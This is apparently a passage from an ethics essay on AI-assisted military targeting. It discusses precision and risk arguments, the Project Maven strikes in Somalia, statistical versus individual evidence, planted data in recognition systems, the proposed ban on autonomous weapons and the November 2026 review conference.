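The best objection is that, without the software, an army may not strike at all. Software that finds people also gives an army more people to attack. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a year without face recognition and hits the wrong person in 30 of them. With face recognition, its error rate falls to 10 percent, but it finds enough targets for 400 attacks and hits the wrong person in 40, so more bystanders die even though each attack is less likely to hit one.

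Lavender seems to have expanded the set of people Israel would target in their homes from a few dozen named individuals to a list of about 37,000. Israel would not previously have struck most of these people at home, so comparing the strikes with cruder bombing makes the strikes look better than they were.

Sellers of targeting software advertise that it increases the number of targets. In a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so the figures may be generous, and they don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

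Defenders of the precision argument can reply that extra attacks are good if the extra targets are dangerous and killing them shortens the war. That may be true, but the army would then have to justify each extra attack against not attacking, and being more accurate than artillery wouldn't be enough.

### Early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia

There is little public evidence on whether such software reduces harm in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, examined American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. Maven is the Pentagon programme that trained software to find objects such as vehicles and people in drone footage. US forces began using it at a Somali airbase in December 2017, according to a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

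Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), an online summary of the investigation, gives the counts in the first three rows of the table. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
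| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike also rose, by about a third. Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm, which counts against the claim that AI made these strikes safer.

The data can't show that the software caused the increase, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted Obama's near-certainty rule there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each.

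The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. That period also had only 64 strikes, so chance could explain some or all of the rise from one in seven to one in five.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls Airwars' data an important source but warns that strikes in Somalia are hard to attribute because several forces operate there. The American military's figures are far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

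A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same period and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could do this, since it rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Even then, the result would be only indirect evidence about mistaken identity, because Maven looked for objects and didn't identify individual people. Manson reports that its first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain, although nobody has said that this figure applies to Somalia. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's more recent accuracy at roughly 60 percent.

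One incident in the investigation is more useful than the totals for assessing the precision argument. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader, near Barisha in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, the survivor, the three men inside were friends on their way home from work at an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, then without the detection the vehicle would probably have driven on rather than been hit by a cruder strike.

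### The risk argument

The precision argument compares methods and says nothing about how likely a mistake may be. A second argument sets a limit on that:

1. Killing someone who isn't liable to be killed is one of the gravest wrongs there is.
2. The graver a wrong, the smaller the chance of committing it that anyone may take.
3. An army that fires at a man it has probably identified takes a chance of committing this wrong.

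An army may therefore kill a man only if it is highly probable that he is liable.

The philosopher Seth Lazar supports part of this in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) and in a later article, *Risky Killing*. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the killer thought it was that the victim was innocent. Suppose two drone crews each kill a tractor dealer by mistake. One crew was 99 percent sure that he was the militia commander, and the other was 60 percent sure. On Lazar's view, the second crew wronged its victim more, because it showed less respect for his life and because its willingness to fire at 60 percent made everyone who might be mistaken for the commander less secure.

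One objection is that holding fire can also lead to innocent deaths. If the man on the screen is the commander and the army lets him go, his militia may kill people next week. A rule based only on the risk of killing the wrong man doesn't account for those deaths.

Lazar and the legal scholar Adil Haque give different answers to this problem. Lazar uses decision theory, weighting each possible wrong by its probability, which can permit a lot of risk when a lot is at stake. Haque is stricter. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he argues that soldiers must not deliberately kill someone unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, and that they must sometimes accept more danger themselves to avoid killing a civilian. He relies on the idea that killing a person is much harder to justify than failing to prevent a death.

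### Whether an important target lowers the bar

A simplified calculation makes the difference clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the man is the commander, *B* the number of lives saved by killing the commander, and *W* how bad it is to kill an innocent man, measured in lives that the army fails to save. If nothing else mattered, the army could fire when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as

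*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*)

Suppose that killing an innocent man is ten times as bad as failing to save one, so *W* is 10.

| Lives saved if he is the commander | Probability required | Wrong men killed for each commander, at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 9% | 10 |

Neither philosopher proposes these numbers, and a more careful version of Lazar's approach could count other things, such as the difference between using a person and endangering him. But pure weighing sets no minimum probability that the man is the target, so if the target is important enough, it permits the army to fire at a man who is probably someone else.

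Most people would find the last row of the table hard to accept, and there are good reasons to reject it. The man in the street has done nothing to weaken his claim not to be killed. His resemblance to someone important is bad luck, and it would be strange if that gave him less protection than a man who resembles a junior fighter.

The figure for lives saved is also unreliable. The army estimates it, usually in a hurry and with an interest in a high number. After the Takhar strike, General Petraeus said the dead man had held a higher rank than ISAF had first announced. Killing a commander might also save very few people if a deputy replaces him within days.

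An adversary can also exploit a sliding standard of evidence. If the army accepts weaker evidence against more senior men, someone who wants it to kill a rival has reason to attach a very senior man's identity to him. The false identity makes the rival a target and also lowers the standard of evidence for killing him.

There is still a case for letting the target's importance count, since it would be odd to require the same certainty for killing a militia cook as for stopping a man who is about to fire rockets at a town. The most defensible position combines the two views. The target's importance and urgency can lower the required probability from near certainty, but not below Haque's requirement that the army reasonably believe it has the right man.

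The commander's importance also gives the army a reason to confirm who he is, with a second drone or another day of surveillance. It is reasonable to act on the evidence already at hand only when the situation is urgent, such as when a rocket is about to be launched.

### The argument from individual evidence

Neither argument so far depends on where a probability comes from, but many philosophers and lawyers think its source matters. In a standard thought experiment that goes back to the law professor Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and the film is too blurred to show which one stood aside. If the state puts one prisoner on trial, the probability that he took part is 99 percent, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him. They would be more willing to convict on the word of a reliable witness who recognised him, even if such witnesses are right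 only 95 percent of the time.

Applied to targeting, the argument goes as follows:

1. An army that deliberately kills a man needs evidence that he in particular is liable.
2. A statistical likelihood is evidence about a group, and it would be the same if he were the exception.
3. A score based on resemblance to known militants is a statistical likelihood.

Killing him on the score alone would therefore be wrong, however high the score.

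Judith Thomson gave the best-known explanation of what purely statistical evidence lacks in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. Six in ten of the taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab, so the taxi was probably red. Thomson held that this isn't individualized evidence against Red Cab, because the company's share of the taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. A witness's statement that the taxi was red does have such a connection if she is right, because she says it was red because it was.

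The strongest objection to requiring individual evidence is that all evidence is statistical. An army trusts a witness or a face match because such evidence is usually right, which is a claim about frequency. An army that insists on individual evidence could also kill more innocent people. If the witness is right 95 percent of the time and the statistics are right 99 percent of the time, acting on the witness produces five wrongful deaths per 100 instead of one. The causal connection between the witness's evidence and the person targeted might not justify the four additional deaths.

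War also differs from a trial because an army is supposed to stop a threat rather than punish someone for what he has done, and the people it protects have claims of their own.

Defenders of individual evidence can reply that a purely statistical method leaves an innocent person with no way to keep himself safe. A man who stays out of the militia can usually expect not to be seen carrying its weapons or giving its orders, but he can't do much about his age, his cousins or the town where he was born. If those facts are enough to get him killed, staying out of the fighting no longer protects him. The method's errors also fall repeatedly on the same people, while a witness's mistakes are more scattered.

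This reply is a good reason for an army to require some evidence of what the man himself has done, in addition to a high probability. It doesn't justify acting on poor evidence just because that evidence is about him in particular.

### Face matches and membership scores

A face match seems comparable to the witness's report, and a membership score to the share of red taxis. The first comparison is mostly right. When the software correctly matches the man stepping out of the car, the score is high because his face is in both pictures. The match is individual evidence, but only of who he is. It doesn't show that he commands anyone, as the tractor dealer's case made clear.

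Membership scores are harder to classify because they combine different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Possible causal link with being a militant | Evidence about this man's own role? |
|---|---|---|
| A face match with a watchlist photograph | None, since it shows only that he is the man in the file | No |
| A recorded call in which he orders an attack | He gave the order because he is a commander | Yes |
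| A courier's pattern of overnight trips | He travels because he carries messages | Yes, though a reporter may travel the same way |
| A cousin in the militia | None that runs through anything he did | No |
| Living in a district where many militants live | Little or none | No |

A score could rest mainly on the overnight trips or mainly on the cousin, and no one could tell which from the number. Evidence about a particular person can also point to the wrong conclusion. Ahmad Zaidan's phone got a high SKYNET score because of his own journeys, but he made them for his work as a reporter.

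Before relying on a high score, an army could check what produced it. If the score is based on a man's relatives, neighbours and age, it may be a reason to watch him, but it is a poor reason to kill him. If it is based partly on things he did, an analyst can look for innocent explanations for them.

Manipulation exposes a weakness in Thomson's test, which depends on what actually caused the evidence. A planted photograph produces a match that looks exactly like individual evidence, but the match exists because somebody forged a record. The army often can't see what caused a match. It can only investigate where the record came from and decide whether its assumption about the cause is still believable.

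### Random errors and steered errors

Suppose an army can choose between two recognition systems that each pick the wrong man 5 percent of the time. The first errs only when two people look alike. The second errs only because an enemy has planted false entries in its data. Is it worse for the army to fire on the basis of a match from the second system?

There is a good case that killing on a probable identity is no worse when an enemy may have planted a false entry than when the same risk of error is accidental. The man targeted is equally likely to be killed by mistake. If anything, the enemy who planted the entry takes a share of the blame that nobody takes for an accident. Accidental errors aren't fair either, since false matches are much more common in some groups than in others.

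But the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. An enemy who can choose the victim will choose someone whose death is useful to him, such as a mediator who is close to arranging a truce or the only surgeon in a besieged town. An accidental error could also kill the surgeon, but only by coincidence. The expected harm from the second system is therefore greater, even though both systems are wrong 5 percent of the time.

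The probability of misidentification also depends on how much risk the army is willing to accept. An enemy who learns that the army fires despite a known risk of false entries has a reason to plant more of them, just as paying ransoms encourages kidnapping. Chance resemblances between people, by contrast, don't become more common when an army decides to tolerate a 5 percent error rate. Lazar's concern about security therefore applies more strongly to planted entries, because a willingness to fire at a given level of risk endangers people more when somebody else can create that risk on purpose.

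Some people would add that it is degrading for an army to become its enemy's weapon. This may explain why such a death seems especially shameful, but it is the weakest of the reasons because it concerns the army's pride more than the victim's life.

If the probability of misidentification and the harm were equal, a single strike based on a corrupted system would be no worse than one based on a system with ordinary errors. As a standing policy, relying on the corrupted system would be worse, because tolerating errors that an enemy can steer leads to more of them. The army can also usually guard against these errors. Some confusion between lookalikes is unavoidable, but a change log or a second source might catch a false entry. An army that neglects these checks when it knows an enemy can reach its records is more blameworthy than one with an equally inaccurate system that nobody can reach.

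### The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people

Autonomous weapons raise these questions most sharply, because once they are activated, no person decides whether the evidence is good enough. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A drone that attacks as soon as it matches one man's face would also be an autonomous weapon, even though its user knows the intended target.

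The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, as well as those whose effects are unpredictable, and restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has similar demands. Several reasons support a ban on targeting people in particular:

- A person can surrender, fall wounded or stop fighting after the weapon is launched. A tank usually remains a military object.
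- With no reviewer, a false record is enough to kill someone.
- A reasonable belief about a target has to be somebody's belief. A commander who releases a weapon over a city for several hours can't have one about each person it will select.
- Armed groups and criminals could use the same weapons. The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that anti-personnel versions could become increasingly accessible to them without a prohibition.

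The ICRC warned in 2024 that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and on a larger scale. The warning applies equally to software that only advises.

The best argument against a ban is that machines may come to make fewer mistakes than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers, partly because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as frightened infantry, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a ban can answer that this repeats the precision argument and assumes the infantry would otherwise have attacked. Recognising people more accurately also doesn't help when the record is false.

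Opponents of a ban also point out that the law of war already covers these weapons, and makes it unlawful to use a weapon among civilians if it can't distinguish them from fighters. They are right, but the law leaves each army to judge its own weapon in secret, and a clear prohibition would be easier to apply. It would still be hard to enforce, because a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at the wreckage might not be able to tell which it had been. States that obeyed the ban could be at a disadvantage against states that didn't.

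More awkwardly, a ban would miss most of the systems that have caused concern so far. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Somalia investigation, it wouldn't cover Maven, because the UN definition requires a single system to both select and strike a target. It wouldn't cover Lavender either, since officers approved its targets, if only briefly. A ban might even encourage armies to add a person who approves every target.

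This weakens the case for a ban as a complete answer, but it does little to show that a ban would be wrong. For weapons that identify people by a face, a phone or a score and fire without human review, the case for prohibition is stronger, at least wherever civilians are present. Such weapons could be more accurate, but nobody has demonstrated this in war, and removing the reviewer removes one of the few chances to catch a false record. Advisory systems need separate rules on how people check their output.

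### The November 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

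The experts already had a draft text to start from, and by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work, according to a UN transcript. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument.

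Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies partly on Reuters, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objection could block the proposal. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the talks, said some formal sessions had also been cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

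Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, since states agreed for the first time to draft an instrument but didn't agree on whether it would be binding. None of the reports mentions any agreement on the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

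Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, so that no single country can veto a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, and their treaty took effect in 1999. The United States and Russia never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might also lack the states most able to build such weapons.
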